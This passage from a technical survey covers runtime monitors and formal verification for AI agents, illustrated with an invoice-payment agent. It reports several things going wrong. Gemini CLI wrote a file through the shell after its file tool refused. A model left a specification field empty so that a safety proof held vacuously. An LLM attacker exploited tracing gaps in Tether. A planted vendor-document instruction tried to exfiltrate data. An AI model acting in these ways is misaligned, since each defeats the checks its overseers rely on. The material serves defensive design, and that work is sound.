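According to Moon and Varshney, the proof does not cover the policy itself, the definitions of correspondence, the Dafny verifier and compiler, or the small piece of code that turns the model's text into an action. These have to be trusted or checked in other ways. The code that produces the action needs less trust than one might expect, because the action must still pass the policy. If the code misreads €4,200 as €42,000, it can produce a wrong request but not a forbidden payment.

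The largest assumption is *effect exclusivity*, which means that every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed action interface and has a corresponding event in the proof. This is complete mediation again, and because the theorem assumes it, a proof of this kind gives little assurance until somebody has found every path from the agent to the bank.

The theorem is also about a mathematical model of the program, which leaves out timing and concurrency. If the day's total stands at €5,000 and two requests for €4,200 arrive together, the running program might check both before it records either. Each would then appear to bring the total to €9,200, and both payments would go out. A proof that treats requests one at a time would not reveal this problem.

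### The test on PocketFlow, and a rule about nothing

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code for building agents. The interface they verified had four kinds of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. They call this work the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

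Proofs of this kind have traditionally taken experts a lot of work, so the two researchers had language models write the specifications and proofs, and had Dafny check them. A model that sees the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, so they withheld the code from the step that formulates the safety property. Three automatic tests then had to pass before the final verification. The first checks that the specification is well formed. Because a specification that accepts anything would prove nothing, the other two damage the proof and require Dafny to reject it.

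They ran the process four times across two workflows, a file-reading agent and a document-retrieval agent, and every proof succeeded. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. The time and token use are low enough that the proofs could be repeated after every change to the software.

But one of the verified rules protected nothing. The second workflow keeps a list of the documents it has read and checks each against a list of permitted documents. The template for the safety rules had no fields for these lists. Instead, it had a field for tool calls and a rule that every tool call must be on an approved list. When the language model had access to the code, it identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty throughout. The rule then held because there were no tool calls to check. Dafny accepted the proof and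 all three tests passed, although no rule governed which documents the agent read.

When the code was hidden, the model used the tool-call field to represent documents, so the resulting rule had some content. Hiding the code does not solve the problem, because this result depended on the model finding a sensible use for a misnamed field. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every field a rule refers to can receive an entry in some run, but they have not built this check. The equivalent problem for the invoice agent would be a proof that every account on the list of paid accounts is in the register, in a program that never writes to that list.

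Proofs about ordinary software can also miss cases that matter. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a tool that proves that a project's existing test programs never crash. For one library, the tool can prove this for every input up to 64 megabytes. But the paper reports that a program that reads twice from the same open file handle makes the library read memory out of bounds, because the theorem covers only the sequence of calls in the test program. As language models make proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove is the harder job.

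The experiment also says little about scale. PocketFlow is deliberately minimal, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

### Proving that a policy excludes an outcome

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) prove properties of the policy itself. Their system guards coding agents with shell access. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds outgoing network requests at a proxy, and records the command's calls to the operating system. It translates these into eleven abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy permits them all, the changes take effect. Otherwise, the system discards the layer.

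The policy is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Lean runs the same definitions that the theorems are about, so nobody has to keep a separate mathematical description consistent with the policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses the same arrangement for agents that call structured tools.

A verification query has three parts: a policy $\Pi$, an initial state $S_0$ and a description $\psi_{\text{bad}}$ of the states that must never occur. The query is safe if no sequence of actions $\bar{a}$, however long, leads from the initial state to a bad one under the policy:

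$$\text{Safe} \iff \forall \bar{a},\ \neg\,\psi_{\text{bad}}\big(\text{exec}_{\Pi}(S_0, \bar{a})\big)$$

A language model drafts a proof, and Lean checks it. A faulty draft fails the check, so nobody has to trust the model. If no proof succeeds, the model searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a bad state. The policy's author can use any sequence it finds to see what to repair.

One property in the paper is that secret data never enters the agent's context, meaning the text that its model has in view. The policy labels data as public, internal, sensitive or secret, in rising order. Let $T$ be the highest label of anything the agent has read so far. The proof shows by induction that $T$ never rises above "sensitive":

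1. At the start, $T$ is at most "sensitive", by assumption.
2. Only two kinds of action can raise $T$: reading a file and receiving data from the network. If the source has label $\ell$, the new value is $\max(T, \ell)$.
3. The policy denies both kinds of action when $\ell$ is "secret", and a denied action leaves the state as it was. So if $T$ was at most "sensitive" before the step, it still is afterwards.

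The argument covers runs of any length, which testing cannot do. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties of the full policy, which has 24 rules. Two of them are that sensitive data can be sent only to local machines and the application's own services, and that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot obtain administrator rights.

They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, in which agents did ordinary system administration or software work, sometimes with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. In 50 of these, the agent had edited a protected file that its task did not mention, which a company might well want to be asked about. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether has to treat the agent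 as having read them.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. According to Sistla and colleagues, no formal monitor can detect the harm in 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because doing so requires a judgement about content, such as whether a change to code in a file that the agent may edit is malicious. The researchers also refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar work. Attacks are also rare in practice. If one run in a thousand were an attack, a monitor with these error rates would stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack it caught.

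Revising a policy can also break a workflow that used to work, even if the revision only loosens a permission, because permissions can be used up. Suppose the invoice agent has two permissions, which the monitor tries in order. The first allows one payment of up to €5,000 to the paper merchant, and the second allows one payment of up to €1,000 to any supplier. The agent pays a printer €800 under the second and then the merchant €4,200 under the first. If the company extends the first permission to all suppliers and the agent attempts the same payments, the printer's €800 uses up the first permission, and the monitor refuses the merchant's €4,200 because it exceeds the second permission's limit. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, use Lean to prove that a revision preserves both safety and the workflows that worked before. Certain changes, such as raising a quota, qualify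 automatically.

### Channels, policies and shells beyond the proof

Tether's theorems start from abstract actions, and the translation of real commands into those actions has not been proved correct. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random sequences of file operations and comparing Tether's verdicts with the correct ones. They also had a language model attack the system on ten tasks, and 40% of its attacks on an early version succeeded. Some exploited gaps in the tracing, which missed hard links (second names for the same file), for example. Two revisions later, no attack succeeded. The theorems could not have revealed these gaps, and ten tasks with one attacker are modest evidence that none remain.

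A policy can also satisfy every theorem and still be wrong for its purpose. The benchmark policy treats unlabelled files as public and allows any action that no rule mentions, which is the opposite of default denial. This makes sense for an experiment on coding tasks, where a stricter default would block much legitimate work, but a company that forgot to label its payroll file would get no protection for it. People still have to specify which data is secret, because the proofs guarantee only how the system treats secret data.

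A proof is less useful when the action interface is wide. The invoice agent's type has a few variants with named fields, and a rule can refer to each of them. If a developer adds a fourth variant that runs a shell command, the type checker accepts any text as the command. The proof then guarantees only that the software passes on approved commands, which may do almost anything. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside its workspace even with permission prompts off. In all five runs, the model wrote the file through the shell instead, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A correct proof that the file tool always refuses such writes would not have stopped the model from writing the file.

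Tether can govern a shell because it observes what commands do, but this requires a much larger trusted computing base. That base includes the host's kernel, the tracing layer, the file-system layer, the network proxy and the unproved translation, as well as Lean. Tether blocks channels that are too hard to trace, such as memory that two programs share. A coding agent can hardly work without a shell, so its operators have to accept this larger trusted base or give up the guarantee. An invoice agent needs only its three tools, so its developers can leave the shell out.

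## The checks an action must pass, in order

No standard specifies which checks a payment by an AI agent must pass, or in what order, even for an invoice agent with only three tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers part of the subject, but it is only a draft concept paper. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would adapt existing identity and access standards rather than create a new framework.

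Researchers have built many of the parts separately. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes systems that place checks before a tool call, after it, or at the moment of the effect. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists others that tie a permit to one exact action, require its authority to be current, or prevent its reuse.

The most complete specification appears to be EBL-Core, which Mengting Wu and three colleagues define in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. It is a conformance profile, a list of conditions a system must meet before its makers can claim that it conforms. A company could write its policies in an existing language such as Cedar and still conform. All four work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, and the only implementation they report is their own.

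Suppose the company now lets its invoice agent pay up to €25,000 a day, and a machinery supplier sends an invoice for €18,400. The agent has already paid out €5,000 today. Payments above €10,000 need the clerk's approval, and the clerk has approved this one until 17:00. EBL-Core begins once a trusted request exists and ends when the action goes ahead. With one step added at each end, the sequence is:

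1. Identify the requester: the person who wants the payment made and the agent that proposes it.
2. Fix the canonical action, the one complete form of the payment that all later checks refer to.
3. Confirm that the action stays within the stated intent.
4. Apply the root policy, which contains the rules that nobody can override in daily operation.
5. Apply the operational policy, which may add conditions but not remove them.
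6. Require valid evidence for every obligation, such as the clerk's approval.
7. Decide, and record how the decision follows from the inputs.
8. Issue a grant, a permission to carry out this one action once.
9. Check again when the payment service uses the grant.
10. Execute the payment.
11. Compare the effect with the action that the monitor approved.

### One form for each action

In EBL-Core, a canonical action specifies the actor, operation, target, parameters, declared effects and required authority. Every field that could affect the outcome must have one definite value. A payment to "the supplier's usual account" would not be acceptable, because a program would choose the account after the clerk had approved the payment.

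The monitor puts the fields into a fixed order and format and computes a digest of the result:

$$\text{id}(x) = \text{Commit}(\text{Canon}(x))$$

Here $x$ is the action, $\text{Canon}$ puts it in the fixed format, and $\text{Commit}$ computes its digest, a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two different actions with the same digest. The decision and the grant both refer to this digest, so if a program later changes one digit of the account number, the action's new digest won't match the one they refer to.

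Fatmi (2026) sets a stricter requirement in *Faramesh*, which describes a control layer for agents from his own company. Any two proposals with the same effect must have the same canonical form. In his example, an English request to deploy the payments service to production and two differently worded tool calls all reduce to one record. This is attractive because an agent then can't get around a rule by rewording its request.

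The requirement is realistic for the invoice agent's three tools but not for a shell, because no program can determine in every case whether two arbitrary commands have the same effect. Someone also has to choose which differences to ignore. Discarding a trailing space and an empty field from an email, as in one of Fatmi's examples, seems harmless. But if a canonical form left out the free-text reference on a bank transfer, the agent could change that reference after the clerk had approved the payment.

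Faramesh also uses the digest to prevent duplicates. Fatmi had 64 workers submit the same action a million times in total and reports that it never executed twice. But two identical actions may both be legitimate. If a company buys the same paper at the same price every week, Faramesh would treat the second payment as a duplicate unless the canonical form includes the invoice number.

EBL-Core has the opposite weakness, because it limits how many times each grant can be used but not how many times an action can be repeated. If the agent submits the same invoice twice, the monitor can issue two grants, and the payment service can use each one once. The company's policy therefore needs a rule that no invoice number may be paid twice.

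Fatmi ran his tests on a single workstation, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. He reports that all of the tens of thousands of attempts to bypass the monitor failed, but he also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. By his definition of coverage, about 7 attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid permit. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced deliberately, but this does not explain why those attempts executed.

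### Intent, two policies and evidence

The stated intent is a structured record of what someone asked for. It lists the person, the purpose, the limits, the details the agent may fill in, and the period when the request is valid. For the machinery invoice, it might authorise a payment of at most €20,000 to this supplier today. The agent may fill in the exact figure of €18,400 but may not change the supplier or exceed €20,000.

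This comparison is reliable only if the record is accurate. If the software that interpreted the clerk's request confused two suppliers with similar names and recorded the wrong one, a payment to that supplier would still fall within the stated intent. EBL-Core does not cover how the request is interpreted.

Next come the two policies. In the example, the root policy $K$ contains the daily limit and the rule that the account must be in the register, and the operational policy $P$ contains the rule about approvals above €10,000. An action has to satisfy both. Let $\text{Allow}(K, P)$ be the set of actions that pass under both policies, and $\text{Allow}(K, \varnothing)$ the set that pass when the operational policy is empty. Then:

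$$\text{Allow}(K, P) \subseteq \text{Allow}(K, \varnothing)$$

Whoever controls the operational policy can therefore lower the daily limit to €20,000 but cannot raise it to €30,000. The proof is that every action in the first set has passed all the tests for the second. It holds only if the software prevents the operational policy from deleting or reinterpreting anything in the root policy.

Both policies can impose *evidence obligations*, which are facts that someone must document before the action may proceed. The root policy might require a current extract from the supplier register, and the operational policy requires the clerk's approval. Each obligation specifies which sources count, how recent the evidence must be and how to treat contradictions. The monitor gives each obligation one of five statuses, and only VALID satisfies it. For the clerk's approval, the other four might arise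 as follows:

| Status | What the monitor finds | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| MISSING | The request contains no approval | Asking the clerk |
| EXPIRED | The approval ended at 17:00 and it is now 17:05 | A new approval |
| CONFLICT | One record approves the payment and another withdraws the approval | Finding out which record is right |
| UNKNOWN | The approval record has a form that the monitor cannot classify | A readable record |

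The obligation requires proof that the clerk currently approves of the payment, so a missing, lapsed, contradicted or corrupt approval record fails the check. If any of these passed, an agent that wanted to avoid the approval rule could omit the record, wait for it to lapse, add a contradictory one or corrupt it. EBL-Core distinguishes the four cases only because they need different repairs.

The monitor is not allowed to make these repairs itself during a decision. A new approval creates a new set of inputs, so the decision starts again. VALID means only that a record meets the declared rules. An approval can be VALID even if the clerk clicked "approve" without reading the invoice.

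### The decision

EBL-Core expresses the decision as a function:

$$\Gamma_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) \rightarrow (d, r, \pi)$$

The inputs are the root policy $K$, the operational policy $P$, the intent $I$, the canonical action $x$, the evidence $Ev$, the context $Ctx$ and the time $t$. The context holds whatever other facts the policies need, such as the €5,000 already paid. The outputs are the decision $d$ (ALLOW or DENY), a reason code $r$, and a *derivation* $\pi$, which records how the decision follows from the inputs.

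Let $Q_K$ and $Q_P$ be the obligations that the two policies impose. The decision is ALLOW only if the inputs are well formed and all of these conditions hold:

$$\text{Bound}(I, x, Ctx, t) \land \text{Permit}_K \land \text{Permit}_P \land \forall q \in Q_K \cup Q_P : \text{Status}(q) = \text{VALID}$$

$\text{Bound}$ is the comparison with the intent, and the two $\text{Permit}$ conditions are the direct rules of each policy, such as the daily limit.

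The function may use only these inputs, so it may not read its own clock, query the network or consult a language model. The same inputs therefore always give the same decision and reason, and anyone who doubts a decision can run the function again. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines a comparable function with three inputs: the tool call with its context, a "passport" that states the agent's identity and limits, and a set of rules. It too must always return the same answer for the same inputs, and it must refuse an expired passport. Checking for expiry requires the current time, which is not a separate input, so the context has to include it, and a developer could easily leave it out. This function's third possible answer, ESCALATE, has no equivalent in EBL-Core, which denies a payment that lacks an approval until somebody supplies one.

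A verifier can use the derivation to check the decision without trusting the component that made it. The derivation contains digests of the inputs, the obligations from each policy, the status of each piece of evidence and the rules applied. EBL-Core then binds the decision, the derivation and the conditions for release into an Execution Release Contract, which carries no authority to pay. A separate component verifies the contract and issues the grant, so someone who obtains a copy of a favourable decision (from a log, say) cannot use it to move money.

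### Which checks can change places

Some steps need the results of earlier ones. The monitor can't judge whether the requester had authority until it knows who the requester is, and it can't compare the action with anything until the action has a fixed form. The clerk must also approve the action after its form is fixed, because otherwise nobody can tell what the clerk approved. The monitor derives the obligations from the policies, the intent, the action and the context, so it needs all four before it can judge the evidence. The grant depends on the decision, and the final comparison depends on the execution.

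The checks on intent, the two policies and the evidence could run in any order, or at the same time. All must pass and none changes anything, so their order doesn't affect whether the answer is ALLOW or DENY, only the reason given when several fail. EBL-Core fixes the order and reports the first failure, so that two implementations give the same reason: malformed input, intent, root policy, root evidence, operational policy, operational evidence. The system in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) instead checks the format, authenticates the claims of authority, looks up the current state, and then confirms that the authority matches the exact effect.

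The order still matters for practical reasons. A company should run the automatic checks before it asks the clerk, so that the clerk doesn't have to review payments that the root policy forbids. Any step that sets money aside should also come late, because money held for a payment that the monitor is about to refuse could briefly block a legitimate one.

### The gap between check and use

The money moves some time after the monitor allows the payment. In between, the approval may lapse, another payment may go out, or someone may alter the request, so a check that was correct when the monitor made it may no longer hold. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

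Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, presented what they describe as the first study of agents based on language models that check something, such as a file, and act on it after it has changed. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, combining three countermeasures, including prompt rewriting and monitoring the state for changes, reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. There is still little research on this problem. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), placed only two papers in this category.

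Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, argues that no improvement to the policy can close the gap. He compares two kinds of system. In a *split* system, the decision and the execution are separate steps, and other events can occur between them:

$$s \xrightarrow{\text{decide}(a)} s_D \xrightarrow{\ e\ } s^* \xrightarrow{\text{execute}(a)} s'$$

An *atomic* system decides whether to allow an action and executes it in a single step, while a split system uses separate steps. Fernandez proves that a split system cannot match an atomic one in all possible runs. In the counterexample, the split system approves action $a$ in state $s$ and records the decision, which gives the state $s_D$. An outside event $e$ then changes the state to $s^*$, in which $a$ is no longer acceptable, but the system still executes $a$. An atomic system has no intermediate state in which $e$ could occur.

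The theorem assumes that outside events can occur at any moment and that the system cannot delay them. In Fernandez's terms, a monitor counts as atomic if it locks the running total from the check until the payment is made, even if its policy engine is a separate program. The practical advice is therefore to lock whatever the decision depends on, or to make the decision and its effect one transaction.

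The problem remains when a human approves the action. If the monitor asks the clerk for approval at 15:00 and the clerk answers at 16:30, the payment would take place in the state as it is at 16:30. Fernandez shows that the monitor must then evaluate the action again, and that this evaluation and the execution must also form a single step.

EBL-Core handles the gap when the payment service redeems the grant. A grant begins as ISSUED and can become CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED, and none of these changes can be reversed. To redeem it, the payment service must present the same action, and the following must hold:

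- The grant is still ISSUED and the time falls within its period of validity.
- The digest of the action matches the one in the decision.
- Both policies have the same versions as before and still permit the action.
- The evidence and the context are the same as before, and every obligation is still VALID.

The check, the change to CONSUMED and the effect must all happen at one logical moment. A second check followed by a separate payment would shorten the gap between check and payment but not remove it.

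Any change to the context invalidates the grant, even if it wouldn't affect the decision. Suppose the agent pays a €20 courier bill after the monitor has approved the machinery payment. The total rises from €5,000 to €5,020, so the monitor has to decide again, although the machinery payment would still be well within the limit. On a busy account, this might happen to most grants. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* describes a system called ATR that distinguishes a mere change of version from a change that affects the decision, and rechecks selectively so that safe actions can proceed.

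### The €18,400 payment and four variations

At 16:40, the monitor evaluates the machinery payment. The supplier's account is in the register, the approval is valid, and €5,000 plus €18,400 comes to €23,400, which is below €25,000. The monitor issues a grant that lasts until 17:00, because a grant may not outlast the evidence it is based on. The payment service redeems the grant at 16:41. Nothing has changed, so the payment goes through and the total becomes €23,400.

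Four changes to this story each run into a different check:

| What happens | Which check stops it | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| The bank account changes after the approval | Match with the canonical action | The digest differs from the one in the grant |
| The payment service is slow and redeems the grant at 17:05 | Period of validity at redemption | The grant and the approval have expired |
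| The monitor checks a €4,000 payment at the same moment, against the same €5,000 | Current context at redemption, in one step with the effect | The first payment has changed the total |
| The payment service presents the grant twice | State of the grant | The grant is already CONSUMED |

If the account changes before the decision instead of after it, the digest in the grant will match the altered action. The payment still fails as long as the approval also refers to the digest of the exact action. An approval worded only as "pay the machinery invoice" would also cover the new account.

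The two simultaneous payments are the hardest case, the same race that a proof about one request at a time would miss. The monitor calculates a total of €23,400 with the €18,400 payment and €9,000 with the €4,000 payment, but both together would bring the total to €27,400. Each payment has its own grant, which the payment service uses once and for exactly the right action, so the problem shows up only if the total is checked again in the same step as the payment. If the €18,400 payment goes first, the monitor must decide on the €4,000 payment again and refuses it. If the €4,000 payment goes first, the monitor refuses the €18,400 payment, although the clerk has approved it.

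The tests in *From Intent to Execution Grant* cover some of this. The authors wrote a small program for one kind of financial transfer, with the grants held in memory, and ran four sets of tests:

- 34 fixed inputs, each with an expected decision and reason. All 34 matched.
- 15 checks on altered decisions and on the life of a grant, such as a second redemption or a changed policy version. All 15 matched.
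- 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to redeem one grant at the same time. Exactly one succeeded in each trial.
- 100 races between redeeming a grant and revoking it. Each had one valid outcome, and no effect followed a revocation.

The repeated grant is therefore well tested, at least within a single program. Neither concurrency test has two different payments competing for one limit, so they provide no direct evidence about the €27,400 case.

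A separately written verifier recomputed the decisions. During development, this exposed a disagreement about whether an empty target made the input malformed or violated the intent. But the verifier and the decision component share the code that produces canonical forms and digests, so if that code omitted the account number, both would accept a changed account. The authors acknowledge that the two are not independent implementations. They also state that the results do not establish readiness for production or the security of any deployment. Nor, they say, can the profile show that the intent is correct, the evidence is true, the policy is sound, every route to the bank is covered, or the payment is faithfully executed.

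### Several payments and one limit

*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, includes an experiment in which three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units. All three checked the budget before any had spent anything, and then each spent 23 units, for a total of 69. This happened in all 30 runs. With a lock around the check and a reservation made in advance, none of 30 runs exceeded the cap.

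More checking by each agent would not have helped. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget, since none of them has the total. Dividing the budget into separate quotas is one remedy, but it wastes capacity. If the company split the remaining €20,000 equally between two agents, neither could pay €18,400, although the whole budget could cover it.

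*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes MasuGate, a monitor that keeps the policy in a separate, readable file but checks it in the same step that carries out the action. The system that owns the data declares which facts each rule reads and which facts each action changes. MasuGate locks only those facts, so payments from different budgets don't have to wait for each other. In the main test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. MasuGate let through exactly 50, while a standard policy engine that was given the current total with each request let through about 81 on average.

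A single global lock and a transaction with the rule written in by hand did the same. MasuGate's advantages over these are speed and convenience. When each operation took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 64% more operations per second than the global lock. Five policy changes required altering 4 lines of trusted code with MasuGate, compared with 22 in the handwritten transaction, though counting lines is a rough measure.

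They also simulated a purchasing process, without a language model, to compare MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit's built-in cost control kept every user within the daily limit. But that control didn't cover team budgets or stock levels, and on average 12.6 of the 71.6 purchases that went through relied on facts that had changed. MasuGate let through an average of 70.6 purchases, all valid. A monitor can therefore enforce one limit and still fail to enforce others, depending on which facts it locks.

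Approvals make the conflict worse because people are slow. If the monitor only rechecks the total after the clerk answers, a smaller payment may already have used up the remaining budget, and the clerk's work is wasted. With a *reservation*, the monitor sets aside the €18,400 when it requests approval, refuses the €4,000 payment immediately, and returns the money to the budget if the clerk says no. In Peng and Wu's test, where each pending approval faced a competitor for the same budget, rechecking alone lost every approval and reservations lost none. However, the company may turn down a good payment in favour of one that the clerk then rejects. Reservations also slowed other work in the prototype when many approvals were outstanding.

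### When the bank does not answer

All these tests kept the money, the total and the grant within one program or database. A bank is a separate system, so the monitor cannot include the transfer in its own transaction. If the connection breaks after the payment service sends the €18,400 request, the money may or may not have moved. If the monitor treats the transfer as failed, it may pay twice or exceed the limit.

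EBL-Core offers little help here. It requires refusal whenever the check and the effect cannot take place at one logical moment, which on a strict reading rules out most payments through a bank. It does accept mechanisms with "equivalent semantics", but leaves their design to the implementer. Peng and Wu recommend a procedure for outside services of this kind, which for the machinery payment would go roughly as follows:

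1. Before contacting the bank, the monitor reserves €18,400, so that the total counts as €23,400.
2. It stores a record of the intended payment with a unique identifier.
3. The payment service sends the request with this identifier, so that the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it.
4. If the bank confirms the payment, the reservation becomes spending. If the bank confirms that nothing happened, the monitor releases it. If the outcome is unclear, the reservation stays.

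They have not built or tested this procedure. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) follows the same principle by keeping a reservation charged while the outcome is unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026) releases a reservation only when the operation certainly did not start. If the case is unclear and no better measurement is available, it charges the maximum. It does not claim that the charge and the outside effect are atomic.

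Until the bank replies, the monitor refuses the €4,000 payment, perhaps unnecessarily. The company can correct a mistaken refusal the next day, but it may not be able to recover a duplicate payment. If the bank does not recognise repeated identifiers, the payment service should check the account before retrying.

### Comparing the effect with the approval

A redeemed grant shows that the monitor released the payment, but not that €18,400 arrived in the right account. EBL-Core assumes that the payment service carries out the approved action faithfully, so the checks so far would not catch a bug that drops a digit or sends the transfer twice.

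*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) includes a check after execution in its Propose-Verify-Act-Verify pattern. One component verifies the conditions for starting an operation, an agent carries it out, and another component verifies the result. A contract for each operation defines success, failure and when to call in a person. The verifiers are separate from the agent, so it cannot certify its own work.

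ElBendary requires ordinary deterministic software for any check that has a definite answer, such as whether the contract is the right version or the data has the right format. Language models may interpret unstructured text and flag concerns, but they do not make the final decision. Ordinary software can check the machinery payment on its own by comparing the bank statement with the canonical action and looking for exactly one transfer with the same account, amount and invoice number. It should get the statement directly from the bank, since a faulty payment service might report its own error as a success.

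The architecture also applies later checks to the agent's memory. After a task, the agent submits the plan it claims to have followed, and a verifier compares it with the logs. Only a plan that matches goes into long-term memory. For an invoice agent that learns from experience, this would prevent a false account of one payment from becoming the model for the next.

ElBendary supports the design with informal arguments and a case study on screening job applicants, but does not measure how often the second verification catches an error. If the statement shows that €18,400 left the account twice, the comparison cannot recover the money, but it can stop the monitor from issuing further grants until someone has found the fault.

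## Rules about a sequence of actions and the origin of data

Suppose the company also lets its invoice agent answer suppliers' questions by email, and the paper merchant asks how its prices compare. The agent opens the folder of supplier contracts, which it is allowed to read because it checks invoices against them. It then sends the merchant a reply that contains a rival's prices. A monitor that judges each action alone would allow both actions, because the agent has permission to read the contracts and to email suppliers. A filter on outgoing mail could search for known prices, but it would miss a reply such as "the others are about a tenth cheaper".

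The company could take away one of the two permissions and lose the work that depends on it. To keep both, it needs a *history-dependent policy*, in which the monitor's decision on an action depends on what happened earlier. The daily payment limit is a simple case, because the monitor has to track what the agent has already paid that day. For the email, the monitor has to track what the agent has read and check whether that material could have influenced the message.

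### Policies on the path so far

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write every such rule as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity and registered details, such as its purpose and owner. The path $P_i$ lists the steps the agent has completed, with the type, input and output of each. The proposed action is $s^*$, and $\Sigma$ is a state the organisation keeps for all its agents together. The result is the probability that $s^*$ would violate policy $j$, although most practical policies return only 0 or 1. As in EBL-Core, the same inputs must always give the same result.

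Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only $A$ and the type of action. A system prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it makes some paths less likely without evaluating any of them. Three of the eight example policies in Kaptein et al. apply to the email.

One policy requires human approval before a high-risk agent acts outside the organisation. It returns 1 if $s^*$ is such an action and $P_i$ contains no human approval. As written, any human approval in $P_i$ satisfies the policy, so if the clerk approved a reply to the printer at ten o'clock, the email to the merchant passes at eleven. The approval has to refer to the exact action, as it does in EBL-Core.

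Another policy limits data export. Like Tether's rule about secret data, it uses the highest sensitivity level of anything read so far, which $\Sigma$ records as $\sigma_{\text{max}}$. For an external message, the policy returns $\sigma_{\text{max}} / \sigma_{\text{ceiling}}$, where $\sigma_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the top of the scale. If the contracts have level 3 out of 4, the email to the merchant scores 0.75. A one-line thank-you note would get the same score, because the score depends on what the agent has read, not on what the message contains.

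The third is an information barrier, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders. It returns 1 if $\Sigma$ records that the agent has received data from one side and $s^*$ involves the other. The record has to be shared across agents because data can reach one agent through another. If a colleague's agent summarises the printer's contract and passes the summary to the invoice agent, the invoice agent's own path doesn't include the contract, even though the agent has received information from it.

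For all eight policies, the monitor can update a small record after each action instead of rereading the whole path. The record might include the highest sensitivity level, whether an approval has occurred and the number of steps.

It is harder to combine the scores. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that at least one policy is violated as

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

This formula is correct only if the violations are independent, which they often are not, since several policies may react to the same contract. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which might be enough to block an action that none of them would block alone. The paper acknowledges this effect, and also that nobody yet has the data to turn the scores into real probabilities. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, treats the scores as measures of severity in its product.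 The paper reports no experiments, so a company could use only the yes-or-no rules with some confidence today.

### Labels that travel from source to message

A path records which events came before an action, but not which of them influenced it. If one agent reads contracts while another answers mail, it is hard to tell from the order of events whether the contracts affected a given email. FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore records a graph whose nodes are events, such as messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow connects two events if the earlier one may have influenced the later one.

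In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The events are:

- $v_0$: a system message configures the agent.
- $v_1$: the user makes the request.
- $v_2$ and $v_3$: the agent asks for the vendor's document and receives it.
- $v_4$ and $v_5$: the agent asks for a sensitive internal file and receives it.
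- $v_6$: the agent tries to send an email to an outside address.

FORGE labels $v_3$ as untrusted and $v_5$ as sensitive. The policy is written in Datalog, a language for database queries in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. With slightly shortened names, the rules that matter here are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Tainted}(e) &\leftarrow \text{Untrusted}(e) \\
\text{Tainted}(e) &\leftarrow \text{DependsOn}(e, f) \land \text{Tainted}(f) \\
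\text{Deny}(a) &\leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \land \text{Tainted}(a) \land \text{HasSecret}(a)
\end{aligned}$$

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label follows the arrows for any number of steps. $\text{HasSecret}$ spreads in the same way from sensitive input. An external message that carries both labels is forbidden. When the agent tries to send the email, FORGE does the following:

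1. It suspends the call and finds the message in which the model requested it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has every event that this message depends on. Without this wait, a slow update could hide the vendor's document from the check.
3. It collects facts about the action: the tool, its arguments and the outside recipient.
4. It adds facts about identity, which it obtains by validating the credentials behind the request.
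5. It adds facts from the graph, including that $v_6$ depends on $v_3$ and $v_5$.
6. The Datalog engine derives everything that follows from these facts. It finds that $v_6$ is tainted and has a secret, and therefore derives $\text{Deny}(v_6)$.
7. FORGE blocks the email and returns an explanation to the agent. A denial overrides any permission. If the engine derives neither, a default decision applies.

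A Datalog program always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives a single result, which suits a monitor that has to return a result before every action.

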